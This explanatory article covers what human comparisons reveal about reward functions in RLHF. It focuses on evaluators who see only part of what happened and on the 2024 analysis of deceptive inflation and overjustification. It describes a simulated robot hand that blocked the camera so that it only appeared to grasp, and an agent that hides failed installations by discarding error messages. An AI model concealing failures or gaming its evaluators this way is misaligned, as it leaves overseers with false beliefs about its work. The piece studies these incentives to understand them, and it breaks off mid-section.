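# Reward ambiguity when human feedback rests on comparisons and partial observation

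## What comparisons reveal when the evaluator sees everything

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to do what people want when nobody can write that down as a formula. People compare two samples of the system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will favour, and developers then train the system to score well with that network. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) counts GPT-4 and Claude among the models aligned this way.

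The method infers what people want from what they choose. Two people who want different things can make exactly the same choices, and then no amount of data on those choices will tell them apart. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Whether human wants are identifiable from comparisons depends on the form of the questions and on how much the evaluator can see. Since 2024 researchers have studied evaluators who see only part of what a system did, but the older and easier case is an evaluator who sees all of it.

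Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states. A kitchen robot is in one state while the egg is whole and in another once the egg is in the pan. The system takes an action in each state, and its policy is the rule for choosing that action. A reward function R gives each state a number. The return G of a sequence of states is the sum of those numbers, often with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's value J is its average return, and training searches for a policy with high J. The score can supply R in a video game, but nobody has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled.

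*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning R from comparisons practical for large neural networks. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in its environment. A person compares pairs of clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equal, or the pair as incomparable. A second network, the reward model, fits an estimate of R to the choices so far, and the policy trains on that estimate. With about 700 choices per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were less consistent, even with 5,500 choices. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices made in less than an hour.

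### From choice frequencies to returns

To fit R to choices, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues used one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. A person does not always pick the better option, but picks it more often the larger its lead. For two sequences A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[G(A) − G(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

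The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The number β is an inverse temperature that sets how reliably the evaluator chooses the option with the higher score. When the temperature is 1, β is also 1 and drops out of the formula. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict a player's chance of winning from the gap in points.

The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so one can run it backwards. If p is the share of the time that a person prefers A to B, then

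G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a person prefers A to B with probability p = 73%. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is 0.995, so with β = 1 the return of A exceeds that of B by about 1. If the same person prefers B to C 88% of the time, the return of B exceeds that of C by about 2. The return of A must then exceed that of C by about 3, which implies a 95% preference for A over C. A researcher can test this prediction by having the person compare A and C. By comparing every sequence with one fixed reference sequence, the researcher learns every return relative to the reference's, but not the reference's own return, because adding 50 to every return changes neither the differences nor the choice probabilities.

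This freedom does no harm. If every return rises by 50, the average J of every policy also rises by 50, so the top-ranked policy stays the same. A wrong guess about β is also harmless here, because it multiplies all the differences by the same positive factor. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons do not determine the rewards' overall level.

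### Why the reward stays looser than the return

Knowing G up to a constant is still less than knowing R, since different rewards for single steps can add up to the same totals. The standard example is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Here the reward belongs to a step between states, a slightly more general set-up than a reward for each state. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with Φ = 0 wherever the task ends. Then replace the reward R for a step from s to s′ by

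R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot must go from the door through the hall to the kitchen, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The first reward function gives 0 for entering the hall and 10 for entering the kitchen, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The second adds shaping from a potential of 10 in the hall and 0 everywhere else. It gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering the hall and 10 − 10 = 0 for entering the kitchen, so the return is again 9. If the robot instead goes from the hall into the garden, where the task ends, the first function gives no reward and the return is 0. The second gives 9 and then −10, so the return is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Comparisons of complete journeys therefore cannot distinguish the two functions, even though the first rewards reaching the kitchen and the second appears to reward reaching the hall.

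Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom of this kind each type of data leaves. Their Theorem 3.9 covers Bradley-Terry choices between complete sequences that begin in a possible starting state. These choices determine R, except that R can take any value on steps the system can never reach and can change by potential shaping if all starting states share the same potential. Shaping lowers a sequence's return by the potential of its first state, so unequal potentials would alter the choices.

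In Theorem 3.8, the evaluator chooses between fragments that may start anywhere and have any length. These choices determine R on every step that can occur, leaving no freedom to shape, because the evaluator could compare a single step, such as the one from door to hall, with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, and so reveal that step's reward directly.

Real experiments fit neither theorem neatly. The clips in the 2017 work were fragments of equal length, so a fixed bonus on every step adds the same amount to both clips in a comparison and cancels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) showed how damaging this can be. In a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, changing the −1 to +1 leaves comparisons between equally long segments unchanged, but the best policy now avoids the goal forever.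 A constant added to each step can therefore reverse the task whenever episodes differ in length, although a constant added to each whole sequence is harmless. Christiano and colleagues removed episodes of varying length from their tasks, but the reason they gave was that the moment an episode ends leaks information about the goal.

### Why noisy choices reveal more

Skalse and colleagues proved that an evaluator with Bradley-Terry noise reveals more about the reward than one who never errs. Choices without errors reveal only the order of the returns. With noise, the evaluator reverses close calls more often than clear ones, so the choices also reveal how far apart the returns are.

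Knox and colleagues give an example in which it matters how much better one outcome is than another. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. A faultless evaluator ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss in both cases, so its choices can't determine whether the agent should gamble. Noisy choices can, because how often the evaluator prefers the win depends on the win's value. With β = 0.1, the evaluator prefers the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9.

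That advantage shrinks fast in practice. With β = 1, the same evaluator would pick the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons in the first case and once in 8,100 in the second, and nobody collects that many answers to one question. People also make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. A 90% preference then implies a reward difference of 2.8, compared with 2.2 under the plain formula, and the frequency alone can't establish which is correct.

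A single choice does not show how often one option would be chosen over the other. In an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, but these choices do not reveal which preference is stronger. The method infers strength from how quickly people answer or how much annotators agree. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to reach the same performance.

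### One constant for every prompt

With language models, evaluators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x and the answer y. Any added amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels from every comparison, so the reward now has one free constant for each prompt instead of a single one. Raheja and Pochhi show the same cancellation in direct preference optimisation, a popular variant that trains the language model on choices without a separate reward model. Its reward contains a term built from a sum over all possible answers to the prompt. This term drops out of the choice probability, so the method can omit it.

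The extra constants do not affect which answer is picked, because the choice is only among answers to the same prompt. But a score of 3 on one prompt cannot be meaningfully compared with a score of 5 on another.

Even within a prompt, comparisons determine rewards up to a single constant only if they link all the answers. If people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, the reward gap between A and C is undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes how sparse these links usually are. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by user votes, had gathered more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, but in typical reward-model data each answer appears in only one comparison. Such data alone determine only the gap within each pair. The other gaps depend on the network, which represents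 answers by their features and gives similar scores to answers with similar features. Sun and colleagues therefore see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, and comparisons across prompts would also link the prompts' separate constants.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, quantified this linkage as connectivity, which measures how tightly the training comparisons constrain the score differences that matter at test time. They trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested every version on one of them, UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many safety-related comparisons, gave 74% and 75% accuracy. Training on SHP, which had by far the highest connectivity, gave 78%, although it produced smaller score gaps.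 UltraFeedback's own training data gave 82%. The results suggest that connectivity is related to accuracy, but the evidence is limited. The study used only four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having the lowest connectivity, and the test labels came from another reward model instead of from people.

### When the assumptions fail

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, a correct model of how the evaluator chooses, and a single evaluator whose preferences don't change. Skalse and colleagues doubt that real data will match the assumed model.

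Suppose preferences run in a circle, with 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 73% for C over A. No set of scores can produce these preferences. Pukdee and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training then settles on the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. If the data contain each pair equally often, the closest fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the strong preferences disappear from the reward. More data makes the fit vary less but doesn't remove this error. In one of their simulations, with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the Bradley-Terry model held and 6.6 where it did not. They also warn that the way people build datasets can cause a poor fit. The model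 fits when the winning and losing answers arise independently of each other, given the prompt, which isn't the case when someone writes the good answer by editing the bad one.

Knox and colleagues question a more basic assumption, that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car that scrapes the wall but escapes. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. If evaluators choose this way, unlimited comparisons always identify the best policies, even when the choices are faultless and episodes vary in length. In the gamble, such an evaluator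 prefers gambling to playing safe exactly when the win is worth more than 10, whatever the outcome of the particular gamble. Regret also predicted human subjects' choices in a small delivery game better than summed reward did. But the model makes a strong assumption, that the evaluator knows what the best decision would have been.

Most datasets pool the choices of many people, which violates the assumption of a single evaluator. The same 73% could come from one person who is torn, or from a crowd in which 73% always choose A and the rest always choose B. The formula gives a difference of 1 in both cases, but in the crowd that number reflects only the vote share, not how strongly anyone feels. The extra information that Skalse and colleagues found in noise is there only if the noise comes from the closeness of the options.

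*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three quantities for each question: the average leaning, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of responses that would be ties or abstentions if the form allowed them. Anonymous forced choices determine only the average leaning. An even split could come from people who waver, two firm camps of equal size, or people who see no answer and pick at random. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the two camps from the other cases. With two camps, strangers disagree half the time but nobody disagrees with their own earlier answer, whereas people who waver disagree with themselves as often as with strangers. Allowing people to abstain reveals the hidden ties. The tests used only synthetic data, but the proof covers any dataset of anonymous forced choices.

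Some reward models are designed to represent disagreement by giving each answer a mean reward and a spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine both, because multiplying every mean and every spread by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this ambiguity only by fixing the spread in advance, so disagreement appears as a smaller gap between scores. The paper also proves that two further labels per answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar, are enough to recover both quantities. In the paper's experiments, other reward models or language models acting as judges supplied those labels, so the results depend partly on those models' judgments.

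### The hand in front of the camera

All these results rest on the assumption that the evaluator sees what happened, which had already failed in some of the 2017 experiments. The standard simulated robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. A person watching a clip cannot see torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. They could do this because they knew beforehand what the clips did not show.

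OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators could apply the right standard to such a clip, and choose with exactly the noise that Bradley and Terry described, and still reward the wrong behaviour, because they were judging the grasp they believed they saw. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

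## The 2024 analysis of evaluators who see only part

The robot hand was a single accident with a simple fix. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the general case, in which people judge behaviour they see only in part. They kept the other assumptions behind the identifiability theorems, so any failure in their model comes from the missing information. They had in mind language models that browse the web or run software in the background while the user sees only the result.

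### Judging by belief

In the model, the AI system sees the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. Different states can produce the same observation, so the evaluator has to guess which sequence of states s produced a given sequence of observations o. The belief B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to s after seeing o. Lang and colleagues require only that these probabilities add up to 1, so the evaluator may reason well or badly.

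The evaluator then values o at the average return of the sequences that might lie behind it:

value of o = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all sequences s.

These values replace the true returns in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a log is consistent with either a good job worth 10 or a botched one worth −10, and the evaluator gives the good job a probability of 0.8. The evaluator then values the log at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, whichever really happened.

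In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, co-author Scott Emmons told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2024) that limited reasoning also motivated the paper. A chess program that examines ten times as many positions as its opponent has, in a sense, access to facts that the opponent can't see. The paper does not formalise this idea.

### What standard training maximises

Standard RLHF has no place for B. It fits a return to each sequence of states as if the evaluator had watched that sequence. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula still gives a difference between two numbers, but these are now the evaluator's values for two observations. If O(s) is the observation that s produces, training recovers the observed return, up to a constant:

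G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all sequences s′.

The average of G_obs under a policy is J_obs, and a policy is optimal according to RLHF if it maximises J_obs (Proposition 4.1 of the paper). Reordering the sums shows that the true average J weights the return of each sequence by the probability that the sequence happens, while J_obs weights it by the probability that the evaluator assigns, on average, to its having happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which develops a more general theory, also arrives at G_obs for standard RLHF.

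The proof requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. If chance affects what the evaluator sees, the choice frequencies are averages of sigmoids, and applying the inverse sigmoid to them no longer gives an average return.

The proof also assumes the learner can assign any return to any sequence. A reward model that scores single states and adds up the scores is more restricted. The true return G is such a sum by definition, but G_obs may not be, because a belief can depend on the whole sequence of observations. Such a model may therefore only be able to approximate G_obs.

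### Two errors and two failures

Lang and colleagues measure separately how far the evaluator rates a sequence too high or too low:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) is the overestimation error.

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)) is the underestimation error.

Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of these errors under a policy. Raising either average misleads the evaluator, and lowering either informs them.

The paper defines both failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which it takes to be one that is optimal under the true reward. A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if both Ē⁺ and J_obs are higher than under the reference. It exhibits overjustification if both Ē⁻ and J are lower. Overjustification is named after a psychological effect in which people who receive an external reward for a task come to depend on it.

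Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan with the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because the parents then think the house is cleaner than it is. In overjustification, the child takes a detour through the living room with the broom so that the parents watching television notice the work. The parents learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and the child blocks the screen.

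### Why at least one failure must occur

Let π* be a policy that maximises the true objective J, and let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs. Theorem 4.5 assumes that observations are deterministic, that π* does not maximise J_obs, and that π_obs does not maximise J. Under these assumptions, π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof is short. If the evaluator rates a sequence 3 too high, then E⁺ = 3, E⁻ = 0 and G_obs − G = 3. If the evaluator rates it 3 too low, then E⁺ = 0, E⁻ = 3 and G_obs − G = −3. In every case G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives

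J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻.

Replacing π* with π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side therefore grows too, which means Ē⁺ must rise, Ē⁻ must fall, or both. If Ē⁺ rises, π_obs meets both conditions for deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If Ē⁻ falls, π_obs meets both conditions for overjustification, because J has also fallen.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result quantitatively in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. For a worse policy to look best, the gap J_obs − J must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. For example, a policy that is 2 points worse can look best only if the evaluator's error shifts by at least 2 points in its favour.

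The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is robust but limited in what it can predict. It does not determine which failure will occur or how much true return will be lost, and it covers only fully optimised policies. The proof uses only one fact about RLHF, that it maximises J_obs. Emmons agreed with Filan that the same trade-off should arise whenever people select what looks best to them.

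Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not avoid this problem, because removing the reward model leaves the fault in the evaluator's choices. DPO is a special case of inverse preference learning, which produces a policy that maximises an implicit reward fitted to those choices as well as possible. Lang and colleagues argue that if the evaluator chose between partial observations, this implicit reward again leads to G_obs.

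### The hidden error message

In the paper's first worked example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. Installing the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card earns a reward of 1. The agent can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card, which earns 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. If the agent adds `2>/dev/null` to the command, any error message is discarded, so a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. Because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, a hidden failure carries an extra penalty r.

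Let the chance of success be 0.5 and r = 1. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability 0.5 to the agent having hidden a failure and 0.5 to it not having tried.

With honest logging, the total is 1 + 10 = 11 after a success and 1 − 5 = −4 after a failure. The average is 3.5, and since the evaluator can see everything from the log, the observed return is also 3.5.

With hidden errors, a failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the true average return drops to 3.0. But an evaluator who sees a silent log averages 1 for no attempt and −5 for a hidden failure, which gives −2. The observed return is the average of 11 and −2, or 4.5. Compared with honest logging, hiding errors raises the observed return by 1 point but lowers the true return by 0.5. The overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation.

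How suspicious must the evaluator be to prevent this? The two policies differ only after a failure. An open failure looks like −4, and a silent log looks like 1 − p(5 + r), where p is the suspicion. Silence looks better as long as p(5 + r) < 5, so the threshold is

p = 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so an evaluator who thinks that 80% of silent logs conceal a failure will still train the agent to conceal failures. A stronger dislike of concealment lowers the threshold, to 50% at r = 5, but the chance of success does not affect it.

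Strong suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. But if the evaluator's suspicion is 0.9, stopping appears to return 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, while an open attempt has a true and observed return of −2.5. In this case of overjustification, RLHF selects an attempt that will probably fail, because the visible failure proves that the agent is not hiding one. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, adjusting the suspicion does not help, because a hidden attempt always looks better than stopping. Standard RLHF therefore never selects the best policy in that range.

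### The unwanted proof

In the paper's other main example, the log can leave out a success. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library. The NumPy installation again succeeds with probability 0.5, and success is worth 5 and failure −1. Default logging records only errors. A verbose setting also records success, but it fills the log with text that the evaluator would rather not read, which lowers the reward by 1. When the log contains nothing about NumPy, the evaluator believes with probability 0.1 that the installation succeeded, and otherwise assumes that the agent stopped after Python.

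The table gives each option's value relative to the true value of stopping after Python.

| After installing Python | True value | Observed value | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Install NumPy with quiet logging | 2.0 | −0.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator values a silent log at 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Quiet logging produces a silent log half the time and an error worth −1 the other half, so the evaluator values it at −0.25 on average. Verbose logging shows either a success worth 5 − 1 = 4 or a failure worth −1, and the evaluator judges both correctly, for an average of 1.5. The evaluator therefore prefers verbose logging, although the true return of quiet logging is 0.5 higher. This is overjustification, because switching to verbose logging reduces the underestimation error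 from 2.25 to 0 but also lowers the true return.

With more trust, the agent makes a different mistake. Above a trust of 0.3, stopping looks better than verbose logging, so the agent stops and gets credit for a silent success without risking a visible error. Quiet logging can never look better than stopping, because at best it leaves the same silent log. Lang and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that no other way of answering the comparisons would solve the problem. In both cases, the best outcome looks identical to a worse one, and trying for it sometimes produces a third outcome that looks different. If the evaluator's choices favour the shared appearance, the system aims for the worse outcome, because that is the more reliable way to produce it. If they favour the third outcome, the system aims for that instead.

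### How far the simulations agreed

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds with a synthetic evaluator. They calculated its choice probabilities, fitted a reward to every state by logistic regression, and computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. They held the chance of success at 0.5 and varied the penalty and the evaluator's suspicion or trust. In the CUDA task, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, the results matched the theory except in four settings, where the agent logged verbosely instead of stopping.

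The limits of state-by-state rewards probably explain these exceptions. If the agent tries NumPy without Python and fails, the evaluator rates the result 1 point below an empty log. With Python installed, the gap is 1 point plus 5 times the trust, because an empty log might have meant success. One fixed reward per state cannot reproduce both gaps. A compromise penalises failure after Python too little and rates stopping too low, which favours another attempt. In the CUDA task, fixed rewards can reproduce G_obs exactly because Lang and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log with and without the drivers.

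The simulations support the algebra, but they can't show that people form beliefs or make choices this way. Other researchers ran experiments with human evaluators.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

In both examples, the evaluator's beliefs stay the same whatever the agent does. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy, understands the environment and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such an evaluator may still misjudge a single sequence, but the errors cancel because the average belief in each sequence equals its true probability, so J_obs = J. Even with no observations, this evaluator could work out a policy's average return from the policy itself.

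In the CUDA task, an evaluator who knows that the agent always tries and hides its errors will read every silent log as a failure. Suspicion is 1, so the evaluator values hiding at its true 3.0, and honest logging has the highest value, 3.5. If the agent instead always stops after the drivers, the evaluator's suspicion of the same log is 0. In the NumPy task, trust also depends on what the agent does. It is 1 when the agent installs quietly and 0 when it stops, and quiet logging has the highest value.

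Real evaluators cannot adjust in this way, because they don't know the policy and training keeps changing it. Filan pointed out that this creates a problem of balance, because evaluators' expectations can shape the system in ways that make those expectations wrong. Evaluators who expect deception 80% of the time may train a system that constantly justifies itself, while those who expect it 1% of the time may train one that deceives them. Emmons replied that one could choose the belief strategically to get better behaviour, but the paper does not analyse how training might reach a good balance.

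The belief is also hard to write down outside small examples. Lang and colleagues concede that people judging a complex environment form beliefs about a few of its features, not about every possible sequence of states. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand do not transfer to the open-ended tasks of language-model agents.

### Is it deception?

The definition of deceptive inflation does not refer to what the AI system knows or wants. Lang and colleagues base their use of "deceptive" on Peter Park and others' definition of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of something other than the truth. The rise in overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents the other goal. Emmons told Filan that the authors left out mental processes on purpose. An agent that happens to suppress an error message and gets better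 feedback for it can learn to keep doing so without any idea of what the evaluator believes.

A critic could answer that this differs from deception as most people understand it. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 definition by Ward and others that requires intention. In their 2025 survey, *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues describe whether deception requires intention as the central debate about the term. The survey's definition also leaves out intention, but it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, whereas deceptive inflation does not require the system to have a belief.

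Filan also raised the difficulty that whether a behaviour counts as deceptive can depend on how badly the evaluator reasons. Suppose a robot opens a refrigerator and a confused owner concludes that it has cleaned the house. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when training has selected the behaviour. One odd misunderstanding would not lead training to favour opening refrigerators, but if the owner rewards the robot every time it opens one, the robot will learn to do it.

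The choice of reference policy also matters. If the reference is the truly best policy, and that policy happens to teach the evaluator a great deal, then a policy that teaches less could count as deceptive. The authors considered letting users of the definition choose any reference, but Emmons said this gave them too much freedom to change what the definition means.

The paper's labels can differ widely from their ordinary meanings, as one of its own results shows. If trust in the NumPy task is 0.9, RLHF selects the policy that installs Python and stops. This agent doesn't hide or prove anything, yet it meets the definitions of both failures. The evaluator credits it with an installation that never happened, which raises the overestimation error from 0 to 4.5. The underestimation error falls from 0.25 to 0 only because the evaluator would have given slightly too little credit to quiet logging,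 the best policy. The definitions therefore describe changes in an evaluator's average errors. They identify an incentive that exists whatever the system intends, but meeting them is not evidence of a plan to mislead.

The term "overjustification" invites the opposite complaint, that it makes something useful sound bad. Filan said that an agent that makes an effort to keep people informed seems rather desirable, especially to someone who has to design the next system. Emmons agreed that the behavior is more a trade-off than a new danger, and accepted the description of it as a tax on caution. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the return includes. If the reward function gives no credit for what developers learn from a clear record, the model will include the effort of producing that record but not its later benefit.

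*RLHS* (2025) makes a related objection that the model's account of harm includes only the user's utility during the interaction, not the later consequences. A user who wrongly believes that CUDA is installed may plan a week's work around it, and the CUDA example can represent that loss only through the penalty r.

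## What stays ambiguous when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Standard RLHF treats judgements as if the evaluator had seen everything. If the developers know exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation, they can instead credit a judgement to the behaviour the evaluator had in mind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, illustrates this with the robot hand. If an evaluator praises the hand when it blocks the view of the ball, and the developers know that the evaluator believed it was holding the ball, they learn that holding the ball is good.

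Lang and colleagues (2024) show that with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, developers can sometimes recover the true return. In other cases, the evaluator's choices also fit return functions that would train a harmful policy.

### What the choices determine

The evaluator's beliefs can be written as a matrix B, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each state sequence. Each row sums to 1. Multiplying B by the return function G gives the values the evaluator assigns to the observation sequences. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula recovers these values, B·G, up to a constant. The remaining problem is to recover G from B·G.

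Lang and colleagues call a return function G̃ feedback-compatible if it would produce exactly the choices that the evaluator makes. In that case B·G̃ and B·G differ only by a constant c. Because each row of B adds up to 1, averaging a constant returns the same constant, and so

B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0.

The expression in brackets, G′, is a change to the return that averages to zero for every observation. The set of all such changes is the kernel of B, written ker B. For example, if the evaluator thinks two sequences are equally likely to have produced a log, raising the return of one by 5 and lowering the return of the other by 5 is one such change.

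There is a second restriction, because a return is a sum of rewards for single states. Let Γ be the operation that turns a reward function into its return function. The image of Γ, written im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function can produce. G and G̃ both belong to it. So does any constant, since all sequences have the same length and a fixed reward in every state gives them all the same total. G′ must therefore belong to it too. This gives Theorem 5.2 of the paper, which holds in both directions: G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

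G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The paper calls the intersection ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the evaluator's choices determine the return up to a harmless constant. Unlike potential shaping, adding a nonzero element of this intersection to the return changes how whole sequences compare, so it can change which policy is best.

When observations are deterministic and at least two sequences produce the same observations, B has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel contains nonzero vectors. Whether recovery is possible then depends entirely on im Γ.

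Random observation errors can do less damage. In one of the paper's examples, outcome a is worth −1 and outcome b is worth 2. The evaluator sees the right label two thirds of the time and considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand. To the evaluator, the label "a" is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 and the label "b" is worth 1, a gap of 1. Developers who know the error rate can work out that uncertainty has shrunk the gap to a third of its true size, so the true gap is 3, even if they don't know which label the evaluator saw each time.

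### The hidden command behind a successful installation

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that discards error messages. Both kinds of success really earn 10, but the choices reveal only their average, weighted by the evaluator's belief. Let q be the probability the evaluator assigns, on seeing a success, to the agent having suppressed errors. By the formula in Appendix B.4 of the paper, a change to the two rewards affects no choice if

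q × (change for suppressed success) + (1 − q) × (change for open success) = 0.

The following numbers are calculated from that formula. Let q = 0.5, lower the reward for open success from 10 to 0, and raise the reward for success with errors suppressed from 10 to 20. Including the 1 point for the drivers, the evaluator values the log at the average of 1 and 21, which is still 11, so no further comparisons of logs could expose the mistake. But if the installation succeeds half the time and hiding a failure carries a penalty of 1, honest logging now has an average return of −1.5 instead of the true 3.5, and hiding has 8 instead of 3.0.

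A much smaller shift would be enough, since hiding becomes the better policy once the shift exceeds half a point. A heavier penalty for hidden failures doesn't prevent this, because it only raises the shift required and the formula allows shifts of any size. A confident evaluator doesn't help either. If the evaluator is certain that every success was open, then q = 0 and the choices contain no information about the reward for suppressed success.

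### Recovering a value that nobody observed

In the NumPy example, a quiet success also has the same log as stopping after Python. Here the developers can separate the values of the two outcomes, because they can infer the value of stopping from other logs.

The evaluator rates a failed attempt without Python 1 point below an empty log, so a failure subtracts 1 point. The evaluator also sees the log in which Python installs and NumPy then fails, and adding 1 point to the value of that log gives the value of installing Python and stopping. With a trust of 0.1, the evaluator values the silent log 0.5 points above stopping. The developers know the trust, so they can divide 0.5 by 0.1 and correctly conclude that a quiet success is worth 5 points more than stopping.

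In the terms of Theorem 5.2, ker B allows one change, which trades the value of stopping against the value of a quiet success. But no reward function can produce that change without also altering the value of some log that the evaluator reads correctly, so the ambiguity is zero. This inference assumes that a failure is equally bad with and without Python. If people minded failure more with Python in place, the developers would get the wrong answer.

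A difference in beliefs can also supply the missing information. Lang and colleagues describe two hidden states that look the same but tend to last for different lengths of time, so the evaluator's belief about which one occurred depends on how long the delay lasts. Short and long delays give different weighted averages of the two unknown rewards, and together these averages determine both rewards.

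Standard RLHF attaches rewards to observations, so it cannot separate two states that look the same, even if the evaluator's value for every observation is already known. This can make the whole problem seem trivial, but a method may be able to separate such states if it attaches rewards to the states themselves and has some further knowledge of what those rewards can be. In the NumPy example, that knowledge is that rewards add up.

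Symmetry can also leave the reward ambiguous. Lang and Forré place a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, where pressing the button earns a reward. The evaluator looks from below and can tell each object's column but not its row. The evaluator's choices cannot rule out a reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image, because the two would cancel in every judgement. The ambiguity disappears if the developers assume that rotated and mirrored arrangements earn the same reward and that only the pressing action can earn one.

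### A test with four settings

Lang and colleagues tried the method on their two examples, with the same synthetic evaluator and fitting procedure as in their simulations of standard RLHF. They changed only the training formula, replacing the true returns with the evaluator's average returns under B. They trained on 28 pairs of sequences.

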